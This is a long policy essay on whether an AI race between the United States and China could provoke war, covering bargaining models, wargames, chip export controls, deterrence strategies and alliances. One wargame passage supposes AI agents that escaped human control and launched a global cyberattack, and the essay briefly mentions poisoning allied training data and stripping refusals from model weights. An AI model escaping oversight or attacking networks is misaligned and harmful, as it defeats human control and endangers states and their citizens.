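In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. It would need more confidence if holding back alone had a worse result: with a payoff of −5 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 87.5 per cent. Two governments that both prefer restraint could therefore race because neither trusts the other enough.

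Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments are as well informed as this argument requires. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. They may also doubt that they could destroy a rival's programme.

Rendall and colleagues still see reasons to worry. The United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. A race between the United States and China would also increase tension over Taiwan and make a crisis there more likely to become a war. One side might have secretly broken into the other's networks before such a crisis, so both might be confident of winning.

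AGI might also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help states monitor agreements or make binding commitments, which would address the main cause of war in the bargaining model. Economic growth from AGI could ease disputes over scarce resources. But these benefits would come mostly after AGI arrived, while the pressure to attack would build beforehand.

The two papers differ mostly on what leaders believe. Katzke and Futerman describe what well-informed governments would do, while Rendall and colleagues suspect that current governments are not well informed. If that suspicion is right, the United States could race for some time with little risk of attack, because its rivals would not see the danger. That protection would weaken as AI became more impressive. A government that had ignored AI for years might take it seriously only when its rival was far ahead,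 and then have to decide quickly whether to attack.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

According to Mazarr, most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of severe strategic disadvantage approaching. They tend to describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. They also value open models, which are less powerful but could help China gain influence abroad. American officials and company leaders assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead. Neither view gives a government much reason to attack.

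Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. That doubt makes an attack less likely for now, but if it is wrong, an American breakthrough could take China by surprise. Delaney's estimate that China will come to fear losing nearly all its power assumes that China's understanding of AI will grow greatly over the next few years. He admits that the Chinese establishment may continue to find the idea hard to accept.

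Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public behavior doesn't clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks "US-associated actors" created and spread almost all of the story that China is racing. Much of the lobbying for the US to race comes from technology companies, which could benefit from lighter regulation. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened export controls on powerful chips.

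Some Chinese scholars worry that talk of an "AI race" could bring one about. A publication from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that such talk makes it politically difficult to propose cooperation without seeming to concede. Rendall and colleagues fear that China may feel forced to race if the idea becomes widely accepted. The CISS paper is good evidence that people near Chinese policymaking can discuss the problem openly, but weaker evidence of what the country's top leaders think.

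China may also expect to do well by staying close behind the United States. If progress is slow enough, or if Chinese developers can copy or steal American models, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. Delaney counts this as a reason for China not to attack. If China is learning from American models, an attack would also target a source of its own ideas.

This strategy works only while the follower can keep up. Delaney warns that China's shortage of computing power might leave it uncompetitive even if it had the same models as the United States. Its access to new ideas could also shrink if American companies kept their best systems for internal use. A Chinese government that had felt safe in second place might then suddenly conclude that it could no longer catch up.

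All this evidence is weak in the same way, because a government that was racing in secret, or preparing to stop someone else, would have reason to sound relaxed about AI. Still, Mazarr's and Rendall and colleagues' accounts fit with the behavior of Chinese companies, which publish the weights of some of their strongest models. A state seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to allow that.

### Would a faster race be safer?

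In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps favours a faster and more open race because it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI, while Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the hazard. Kreps expects openness to give governments a common understanding of the risks. She sees AGI less as a weapon than as "cognitive infrastructure" that could improve forecasts and reduce misunderstandings once it arrives. Until then, she thinks governments have ways to manage the uncertainty.

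Brundage argues that the shortcuts companies already take to keep up with competitors will matter more as AI improves. He forecast in 2025 that AI could do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and that it would make cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop. Governments would have little time to write careful rules, and a government that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first.

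The two arguments concern the length of the uncertain period and the monthly chance of war, which together determine the total risk. If the period lasted 60 months, with a 1 per cent chance of war in each, the total chance would be about 45 per cent. If a race three times as fast shortened the period to 20 months but raised the monthly chance to 3 per cent, the total would be about 46 per cent. The faster race would be safer only if it less than tripled the monthly chance. Nobody has measured these monthly chances, and the ones used here are much higher than most analysts would accept.

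Kreps's case also depends on the race being open, and speed may make it less open. A company that fears losing a short lead has more reason to hide its results, and its government may encourage it to. The collection's editors think the dispute probably depends on whether competition makes companies and governments more secretive. If it does, a faster race would bring all the hazards Brundage describes without the shared understanding Kreps hopes for.

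### What players do in exercises

No government has had to decide whether to attack a rival close to AGI, so researchers have asked people to act out similar decisions. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, players advised the president in a simulated meeting of senior American officials. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs.

The players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it called AGI and asked for direct government support. The players had to judge whether each claim was plausible and decide how to respond.

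Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage gave more aggressive advice, including measures that would have bypassed normal government procedures. They also gave more weight to options that might help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Players who worried more about AI's dangers to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

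These results fit Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on belief. However, the players arrived with their own beliefs instead of being randomly assigned them. People who distrust China might both expect a large first-mover advantage and favour tougher action, in which case their belief in that advantage would not be causing their advice. Six runs are also too few to estimate how often an outcome would occur. If players never recommended an attack in six independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 39 per cent.

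In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) used a larger game about cyber weapons and nuclear crises, with 580 players, to test whether uncertainty about technology would lead players to strike early or hold back. They varied whether players had a way to interfere with the rival's nuclear command systems and whether the players' own systems had a weakness.

In the game, fear of a weakness did not give players an immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, though players who knew of a weakness were more inclined to delegate or automate launch decisions. Confidence in their own cyber weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged them to target the rival's nuclear forces. The game was not about AGI, but its results give some support to the view that a confident leading state may be more dangerous than a frightened lagging one. They are also some evidence against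 Kreps's concern about uncertainty, at least for decisions within a single crisis.

Players in another RAND exercise also advised the president, but on a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on this scenario identifies establishing who was responsible as a central problem. A government that wrongly blamed its rival for such an attack might retaliate against an innocent state.

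Researchers have begun to use AI in place of some human players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which AI systems played two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a cyber exercise in which a trained AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS considers the imitation effective and suggests using similar agents to play Moscow or Tehran.

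AI players make it possible to run a war game thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. Games with human players can't do this, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence. Players' backgrounds influence their decisions in ways that are hard to control for, their moods vary from day to day, and testing every combination would take too many games to be practical. But a thousand runs with the same model may only give a precise measure of that model's tendencies, and an AI player that sounds like China's leaders could still choose differently from them in a real crisis.

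The same article notes a related fault in human players, who are more strongly biased towards action during a game than real officials are in a crisis. People who have set aside a day to play want something to happen, while a president can wait, ask for another report or leave the problem to a successor. Games may therefore exaggerate how readily governments would attack.

Wargames are still useful for finding out what information players ask for and which assumptions they disagree about. A separate War on the Rocks article about Tantalus, a cyber deterrence game, argues that games also let researchers observe successes and failures of deterrence they could not otherwise see. It defends the method modestly, on the grounds that researchers might have no data at all without wargames.

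## What can leading and lagging states do on their own?

Without a treaty, a state can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks it, or try to convince rivals that its lead will not harm them. But protection is expensive and leaves gaps, threats do little against attackers who can hide, and rivals have good reason to doubt a promise not to use overwhelming power. Lagging states also have some cheaper options that alarm hardly anyone, such as using other countries' published models and patching their own networks faster.

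Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calls the three approaches "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". He argues that fear of a rival's AI leads to war only if leaders also decide that attacking is a good idea, and many hostile states have decided it wasn't. He sees no obvious reason why AI should make deterrence less effective, unless leaders come to believe that AI has made the world much more dangerous.

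### Making an attack likely to fail

An attacker could target data centres, chips, staff, power lines or the models themselves, with methods ranging from missiles to blackmail. The defender can try to intercept attacks, hide important sites, strengthen buildings and software, or keep spare capacity so that work continues after an attack. Some of that capacity could be in allied countries.

A rival can consider these defences when deciding whether to attack, without guessing what the defender will do later. But the defender has to accept their burdens in advance, including slower research, even if nobody ever attacks. An attacker can also choose the weakest point, so protecting nine sites out of ten may achieve little. Mueller thinks the size and variety of the American AI industry already make it hard to cripple. He also expects private companies to resist costly precautions against a threat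 they don't take seriously.

Defences deter poorly when an attempt costs little compared with what the attacker could gain. If a hacking attempt costs $1 million and has a 2 per cent chance of causing a delay worth $1 billion to the attacker, it gains $20 million on average. Even if better security cut the chance of success to 0.2 per cent, the average gain would be $2 million, still twice the cost.

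As part of Mueller's first approach, a state would "preempt" a rival by destroying its means of attack before the rival could use them. If the United States or China did this to the other, it could start the war it was trying to avoid.

### Threatening to retaliate

The United States already pays for armed forces able to fight China, so threatening to retaliate may cost it less than protecting every data centre. But the threatened harm has to go beyond the attacker's own AI industry, because a lagging state might accept losing its AI programme if it could destroy the leader's better one.

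Nuclear weapons probably discourage a large missile attack on American or Chinese data centres, but few people would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons over a corrupted training run. The threshold for a nuclear response lies somewhere between these cases, and perhaps neither government knows in advance where it is. A leader can make a threat more believable by announcing exactly what would trigger it, but a rival can then safely do anything just short of that.

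Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. A state could not bomb American data centres anonymously, but it might hope to hide sabotage or a cyberattack. In the example below, the attacker gains 10 from a successful attack and loses 20 if the victim retaliates. The victim retaliates half the time when it identifies the attacker, and never otherwise.

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Chance that the victim identifies the attacker | Average gain | Average punishment | Result |
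|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 100 per cent | 5 | 10 | No attack |
| 50 per cent | 40 per cent | 5 | 4 | Attack |
| 30 per cent | 40 per cent | 3 | 4 | No attack |

Secrecy makes the attack worthwhile in the second row, and better protection makes it unattractive again in the third, so the two approaches can support each other. Mueller also points out that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. He considers the ability to trace attacks wholly desirable because it gives a state no new way to hurt anyone.

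### RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) present a plan based on protection. It draws on the Cold War, when the superpowers built forces that could "ride out" a nuclear strike and still retaliate. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI over winning the race or slowing it down. They propose spending money on making the AI industry more resilient and on countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons as they appear.

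*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous critique published on a blog, describes the plan in more detail. A new Strategic AI Response Agency would quickly develop countermeasures, and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI abroad. The plan would also fund strengthening and dispersing AI facilities and protecting the people who work in them. It rejects large attacks on rivals' AI facilities because they could lead to catastrophic escalation.

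According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller object to an all-out race partly because it relies on too many assumptions. The United States has to reach AGI first, the benefits have to come quickly, they have to last, rivals have to refrain from attacking, and the disruption to society has to stay manageable. If these five assumptions are independent and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 33 per cent, whereas resilience would be useful whether or not they hold.

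The critique's best objection is that AI might improve itself too quickly for resilience to help. A country could come through the transition with its data centres intact and still be too far behind to catch up. Rideout can't help in that case, except by making it less likely that someone starts a war first.

The critique also points to a contradiction in how the plan relies on intelligence gathering. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that a state could tell when a rival was close to AGI, yet they expect the new centre to spot dangerous applications in time. Large physical systems, such as missile defences, are easier to detect than new models, which partly answers the objection. But this doesn't apply to cyber weapons, which can be as hard to detect as the models that helped write them.

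The plan's cost is harder to judge. The critique says that the plan is presented as relatively cheap, but that duplicating data centres and protecting staff could be expensive and slow research. It gives no estimate of its own. It adds that new agencies often slow decisions, that companies might not cooperate, and that China could mistake the preparations for a sign that the United States expected a confrontation.

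A RAND paper on managing AI risk suggests that resilience could also give states an advantage if damaging AI incidents become common. This would apply to lagging states too, since a country doesn't need the best models to recover quickly from a failure.

### Chip controls and China's reply

Export controls protect a lead by denying rivals what they need to catch up. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and it both loosened and tightened its rules in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, and officials now consider each application separately. According to the Federal Register (2026), exporters must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chip, that making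 it for China will not take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security.

On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed licences to supply companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there, wherever those companies operated. But a Chinese company that could not legally buy a chip could still rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*).

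The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on 16 November. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule is meant to stop companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes from training advanced models in data centres abroad. Data centre operators must find out who owns or controls their customers. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling routes. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

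China had proposed controls of its own a month earlier. Its draft of 16 October covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of core technology for large models trained on sensitive national data and for AI agents that serve defence, core government work or vital information networks. It would also ban exports of some designs for advanced AI chips. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

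China's draft AI export restrictions would limit running certain Chinese models overseas, but customers abroad could still use them through a programming interface without receiving the weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases. States that rely on China's published models would therefore lose little at first, but they could lose more if Chinese companies later published fewer of their best models.

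### Do the controls make war more or less likely?

American chip controls seem to have limited China's computing power more than the quality of its models. Nobody knows how good those models would be if China could buy chips freely, so the fact that they lag only slightly behind American models doesn't prove that the controls have failed.

The controls have leaked. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly disguising the destination of servers containing restricted chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than 50 Chinese tender documents, which found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Megaspeed reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with the chipmaker Nvidia, and some of those chips may have ended up in China, according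 to CyberScoop.

Dodge and Hochberg want much stricter controls on hardware, cloud access, software and skilled people. They argue that China would cheat on any AI treaty and that inspectors could not catch it, since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. They therefore think the United States should use its advantages while it has them, and they cite estimates that US control of key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing those estimates and the evidence of leaks.

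The estimate could be bad for peace, because American leaders who believe their advantage will fade within ten years have a reason to exploit it before then. Chinese leaders also have a reason to worry about falling further behind if they believe the controls will hold. The controls slow China's rise and strengthen the American position, so they can reduce American fear while increasing China's.

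Japan's reaction to the American oil embargo in 1941 is a warning about export controls on chips. But Japan's navy would have stopped sailing when its oil ran out, while the chips China already owns will keep working. A shortage of new ones would put China at a growing disadvantage without forcing it to decide by a particular date whether to fight. Controls could still raise the danger of war over Taiwan, because China has less to lose from the destruction of Taiwanese chip factories if it can't buy their best products.

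In the bargaining model, a steady gap does not by itself lead to war. Controls that kept China a constant distance behind might therefore add little to the risk of war, however much China resented them. They would be more dangerous if AI suddenly turned extra computing power into military strength, since the state with fewer chips could then expect a large and lasting loss.

China has so far responded with diplomacy and economic threats. Its foreign ministry accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing" its high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. China supplies minerals that American industry needs. It had suspended a ban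 on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November.

Three days after the American announcement, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a friendly summit in Shenzhen, but it left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network (*Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026) that Chinese officials blame the new controls on divisions within the American government, which gives Xi a reason to stay close to Trump. This suggests that China still expects to do better by bargaining than by force. It is weaker evidence of what China would do if its models fell years behind.

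### Reassuring a rival

A state decides whether to attack by comparing what it expects from war with what it expects from peace. Japan attacked in 1941 because its leaders thought peace would ruin them, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same about a decisive defeat in the AI race. The leading state can make peace look better to its rival by sharing some technology or by letting outsiders see more of what it is doing. In September 2026, for example, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

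Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. Chip sales could work this way, because a buyer always needs newer chips and the seller can stop supplying them. But a government that loosens its rules in January and tightens them in November gives the buyer little reason to count on the reward. Mueller also warns that rivals trust actions more than words and that a bad reputation changes slowly.

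Reassurance can conflict with the other two approaches. Sharing technology may calm a rival but also make it better at attacking. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their AI facilities vulnerable to sabotage so that no state can win alone, while Rideout recommends the opposite. If China were relying on its ability to stop an American breakthrough and the United States began strengthening its data centres, China might see its window to act closing and strike before the work was finished.

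### Promising not to crush rivals

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could make a believable promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call "trampling". They are not sure that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but they assume it might be, because the prospect alone could lead rivals to start a war.

The promise would have to cover private companies as well as the government. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat people at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's achievement as a sign of American state power, so promises about how the Pentagon uses its own systems might not satisfy them.

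Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal, which are actions that back up a promise by making the state pay something.

| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public vow to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow rules | An aggressive state would pay too, to keep rivals calm |
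| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to keep funding that work | The same |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its word | A deposit with a third party | The deposit may be small compared with the gain from cheating |

Another kind of commitment, a "foreclosure guarantee", would make trampling impossible. For instance, developers might build models that cannot design new weapons or that refuse all requests to do so. But developers can't yet make refusals reliable, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. A rival would also have to check every known model and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a model that never worked on weapons could help with ordinary science that later led to them, or help build a successor without the same limits.

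Companies, the Pentagon and Congress could all act now. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how their models should behave. The Pentagon could let more members of Congress see its most secret weapons programmes. Congress could also demand a say before the president uses force. An earlier war powers bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. A disarming strike by AI weapons might involve no soldiers and take less than a week, so a new law would need different wording.

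These measures could backfire. A government that publishes rules for AI-designed superweapons might lead its rivals to think it expects to have some soon.

Patell and Guest also describe mechanisms that no government is likely to accept today. In an escrow scheme, the United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it broke its promise. For example, it might put many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. "Active shields" would be weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and "automatic degradation" would destroy or lock important American assets if the United States struck first.

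### Why the promise fails in the hardest case

In the hardest case, everyone knows that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and that nobody else will. If crushing its rivals were worth 100 to it, a deposit of 10 would not deter it. A deposit of more than 100 might, but a president would struggle to persuade voters to hand over so much. AI could also make the economy grow so fast that a deposit that looks enormous today would soon be trivial. Patell and Guest suggest depositing historical treasures, because AI could not make more of them. A state with overwhelming power might take its deposit back, although it would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time.

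Rivals would also have to trust people who are not yet in office. Elections bring in new leaders, and leaders can change once they have enormous power. No current official can show how a future president would behave with more power than anyone has ever held.

But rivals are unlikely to be so certain, and uncertainty makes their fears easier to calm. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then be the one to gain it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would use the advantage to crush China. Multiplying these gives a 10 per cent chance of being crushed. Suppose also that an attack would halve this risk but carry a 4 per cent risk of a nuclear war that China considers equally bad. The attack removes 5 percentage points of risk and adds 4, so it looks slightly better than waiting.

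If American promises halved China's fear of American intentions, from 40 to 20 per cent, the attack would reduce China's risk of being crushed by only 2.5 percentage points, and China would do better to wait. If China were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same promises would be far from enough. The United States would have to convince China that the chance of being crushed was below 8 per cent, but it might need to do so for only a few years if China expected to catch up.

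### What a lagging state can do

A lagging state can let the leading state do the expensive work and then copy or steal the results, a strategy that may already appeal to China. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders would have even less reason to attack if they doubted that the American government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

Smaller states can also be fast followers by training their officers to use published models before a neighbour does. They gain more if they also own enough chips to run the models in a crisis, when rented computing power might become unavailable.

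Some of a laggard's other options would frighten its rivals.

| Step | What the laggard gains | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Use published models | Ability close to the leader's, at little cost | Little alarm, unless a neighbour fears the new use |
| Patch networks and isolate vital systems | Fewer ways in for an attacker | Almost no alarm |
| Hide, move and disperse nuclear forces | A better chance of being able to retaliate | Some alarm if the rival cannot tell whether the forces are growing |
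| Steal models from a rival's networks | A faster way to catch up | Considerable alarm, because the same access could allow sabotage |
| Build more warheads | A larger force after an attack | Considerable alarm, and perhaps an arms race |
| Adopt launch on warning | Less risk of losing weapons on the ground | Severe danger from false alarms |

Faster patching is probably the best place to start, because a country can do it without having its own AI. Delaney points out that air-gapping nuclear command systems also helps, even against a much better hacker. Neither step makes it easier for the country to attack others.

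Dispersing missiles quietly is harder. To deter an attack, a laggard has to convince its rival that enough missiles would survive, without revealing where they are. A government that announces a five-year plan to hide its missiles tells its rival how long they will remain exposed, so it may do better to start with decoys and netting, which it can put in place before the rival has time to respond.

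## Can alliances protect members that lag in AI?

An alliance can give a lagging member better software within months, and it can threaten to fight anyone who attacks that member. But it cannot make the member's forces use the software well, and a state that gets its AI from a stronger ally can lose access to it suddenly. Alliances probably help most against a neighbour with a temporary lead, whose window of opportunity may close once allied help arrives. They help less if a rival great power is ahead of the whole alliance.

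### How a rival can exploit a gap inside an alliance

*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) predicts that AI will divide alliances into "haves" and "have-nots", because members differ in money, skilled staff and public support for military AI. NATO had a similar problem over Kosovo in 1999. Many members had few precision-guided weapons or had not trained people to use them, so a handful of allies had to carry out the air campaign. If such a gap lasts, the more capable members may resent doing most of the work, and a rival faces fewer capable opponents.

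Public opinion can widen the gap. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. South Korea and Germany both host many American troops, and either government could refuse to let its allies use such weapons on its territory.

Allies may also be unable to share the data that AI needs. Software that recognises missile sites has to learn from many pictures of them, and the raw pictures can reveal how good a country's satellites are. Governments also worry about what their partners will do with information. Turkey, for example, may have attacked Kurdish forces in Syria using intelligence meant for the fight against Islamic State.

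When allies pool their data, a rival can "poison" it, for instance by adding altered pictures so that the software overlooks real launchers. Lin-Greenberg expects rivals to try this through whichever member has the weakest security. If each of NATO's 32 members had a 98 per cent chance of keeping intruders out of its shared data in a given year, and these chances were independent, the chance of at least one intrusion would be about 48 per cent. If one member had only an 80 per cent chance, the figure would rise to 57 per cent. Helping the weakest member is therefore not enough, and the alliance also has to limit how far an intruder can get.

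Faster warfare gives allies less time to agree on a response. A government that distrusts AI may want people to check an AI system's warning that its allies already believe. A rival could add to the delay with a fake video of an allied leader threatening to abandon the alliance. Even if experts exposed the video the next day, it might already have delayed the response.

An alliance leader with much better AI might decide that it needs its allies less. Allies have traditionally offered troops, bases and intelligence, and AI could replace some of the troops and analysts. But AI has made other contributions more valuable. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and an ally on a rival's border can collect data that the leader can't. Members that offer little except soldiers are probably most at risk of losing protection.

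### What has changed since 2020

When Lin-Greenberg wrote, military AI usually meant a separate program for each task, trained on its own large dataset. A country without the data and engineers could not build one. Today a government can rent or download a general-purpose model that handles many kinds of staff work. This makes it easier for a lagging country to catch up in models, though it may still lack chips and trained people.

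In 2020, the main fear about sharing was that allies would withhold data from one another. Since June 2026, they have also had to worry that the strongest ally will deny them access to its AI models.

Allies can help a lagging member in several ways, which address different kinds of attack.

| Help | Attack it mainly addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to frontier models and compute | A third state uses a temporary edge | The target gets similar tools before the attacker is ready |
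| Joint military systems | A leading rival or a third state exploits its edge | Members see the same threat and can respond together |
| Pooled research | A leading rival exploits its edge | The alliance has a better chance of keeping up over several years |
| Help with cyber defence | Any attack that relies on hacking, including a laggard's sabotage of AI facilities | The attacker finds fewer ways in |
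| Extended deterrence | Any attack on an ally or on AI facilities it hosts | The attacker has to expect a wider war |

None of these protects a member from pressure by its own strongest ally.

### Access to restricted models

The American order that suspended foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 applied to allies as well as rivals. Anthropic needed a licence to give access to any foreign person anywhere, including its own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The order came while the United States was meeting its six G7 allies, as Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

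"Trusted" American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). OpenAI gave a new model a limited release on the same day, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

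Australia regained access to only the less restricted of the two models even after the American government lifted its controls, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic’s Fable AI but not Mythos*. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, a group of allies that has shared signals intelligence for decades, so a long history of sharing secrets does not guarantee access to a model. Constantin reported that, during the suspension, Anthropic seemed to be deciding case by case which early users could keep an older version. An ally may therefore have to satisfy both the American government and a private company.

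Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile. The suspension lasted 18 days. Azerbaijan's war over Nagorno-Karabakh lasted 44 days, so a defender that lost its best model for 18 days of such a war would be without it for two-fifths of the fighting.

A government can limit this danger by keeping an open-weight model ready as a backup. The backup would be a few months behind the best closed model, and further behind on cyber tasks. It would help only if the government already had the chips to run it and its staff had practised switching to it.

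### Sharing chips

In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software to partner countries. Washington has also loosened its export rules for some buyers, and in July 2026 it moved the United Arab Emirates into a group usually reserved for close allies and partners. But Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* cautions that private AI companies there may gain little at first, because their most useful benefits depend on official approval through a process that the US government has not yet defined.

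A state can cooperate with a partner on AI while suspecting that restricted technology leaks through it. In 2019 the United States and Singapore agreed to work together on AI for national security, starting with disaster relief. Yet the Commerce Department's November chip rule treats Singapore, among other countries, as a likely smuggling route.

Chips on a country's own soil are harder for a foreign supplier to cut off than rented ones, but they can make the host a target. A state that wanted to slow American AI might think it safer to attack an American company's data centre in a smaller country than one in Virginia. A leading state that places chips abroad may therefore have to extend its promise of protection to them.

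### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO's largest AI project gives its headquarters a shared system, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It connects the alliance's command systems and lets staff use AI models on the combined data. NATO completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO considered no competing supplier and that the purchase took only six months, one of the fastest in the alliance's history.

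NATO was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters by March 2026, a senior officer told Janes. The system reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO has also approved it for classified networks. It now has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. NATO's team built more than 50 applications for it in 2025, Rozouvan reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. NATO has adopted Maven rapidly, but these figures don't measure whether commanders make better decisions with it.

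Maven partly solves the data problem. A member can tag a satellite picture "not for targeting", and the system will keep it out of targeting work. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the project's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that older databases relied on security at the perimeter, and anyone who got past it could see everything. Tags on each piece of data can limit the damage from a break-in. They offer less protection against data poisoning, because a false picture can still carry a correct tag.

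Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) points out that NATO bought Maven during disputes with the Trump administration over tariffs, Ukraine and the future of the alliance. Colonel Arnel David, the American officer who directs the project, says NATO has "full sovereignty" over it because the data sit on NATO's own servers and NATO controls every update. Maven can also run models from different companies, including France's Mistral. NATO could therefore probably keep using its current version if relations with Washington broke down, but it would have trouble improving the system without Palantir's help.

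Maven also helps NATO's headquarters more than the armies NATO commands. A Montenegrin officer on the staff can use the same software as an American one, but Montenegro's units get no new drones or jammers from it. Lubecke wants to offer the system more widely within the alliance.

### AUKUS and pooled research

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States formed AUKUS in 2021. Its first pillar will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Under the second, the three countries develop other military technologies together, including AI. The Australian Department of Defence describes a series of trials, and *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) reports a more recent trial.

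| Date | Place | What the partners did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Australian and American coasts | Controlled each other's autonomous systems from across the Pacific |
| July 2025 | Australia | Used jointly developed AI on an Australian P-8A patrol aircraft to search for submarines |
| Late 2025 | Australia's east coast | Tested about 30 new systems, with more than 200 people taking part |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Exchanged drone and sensor data in near real time |
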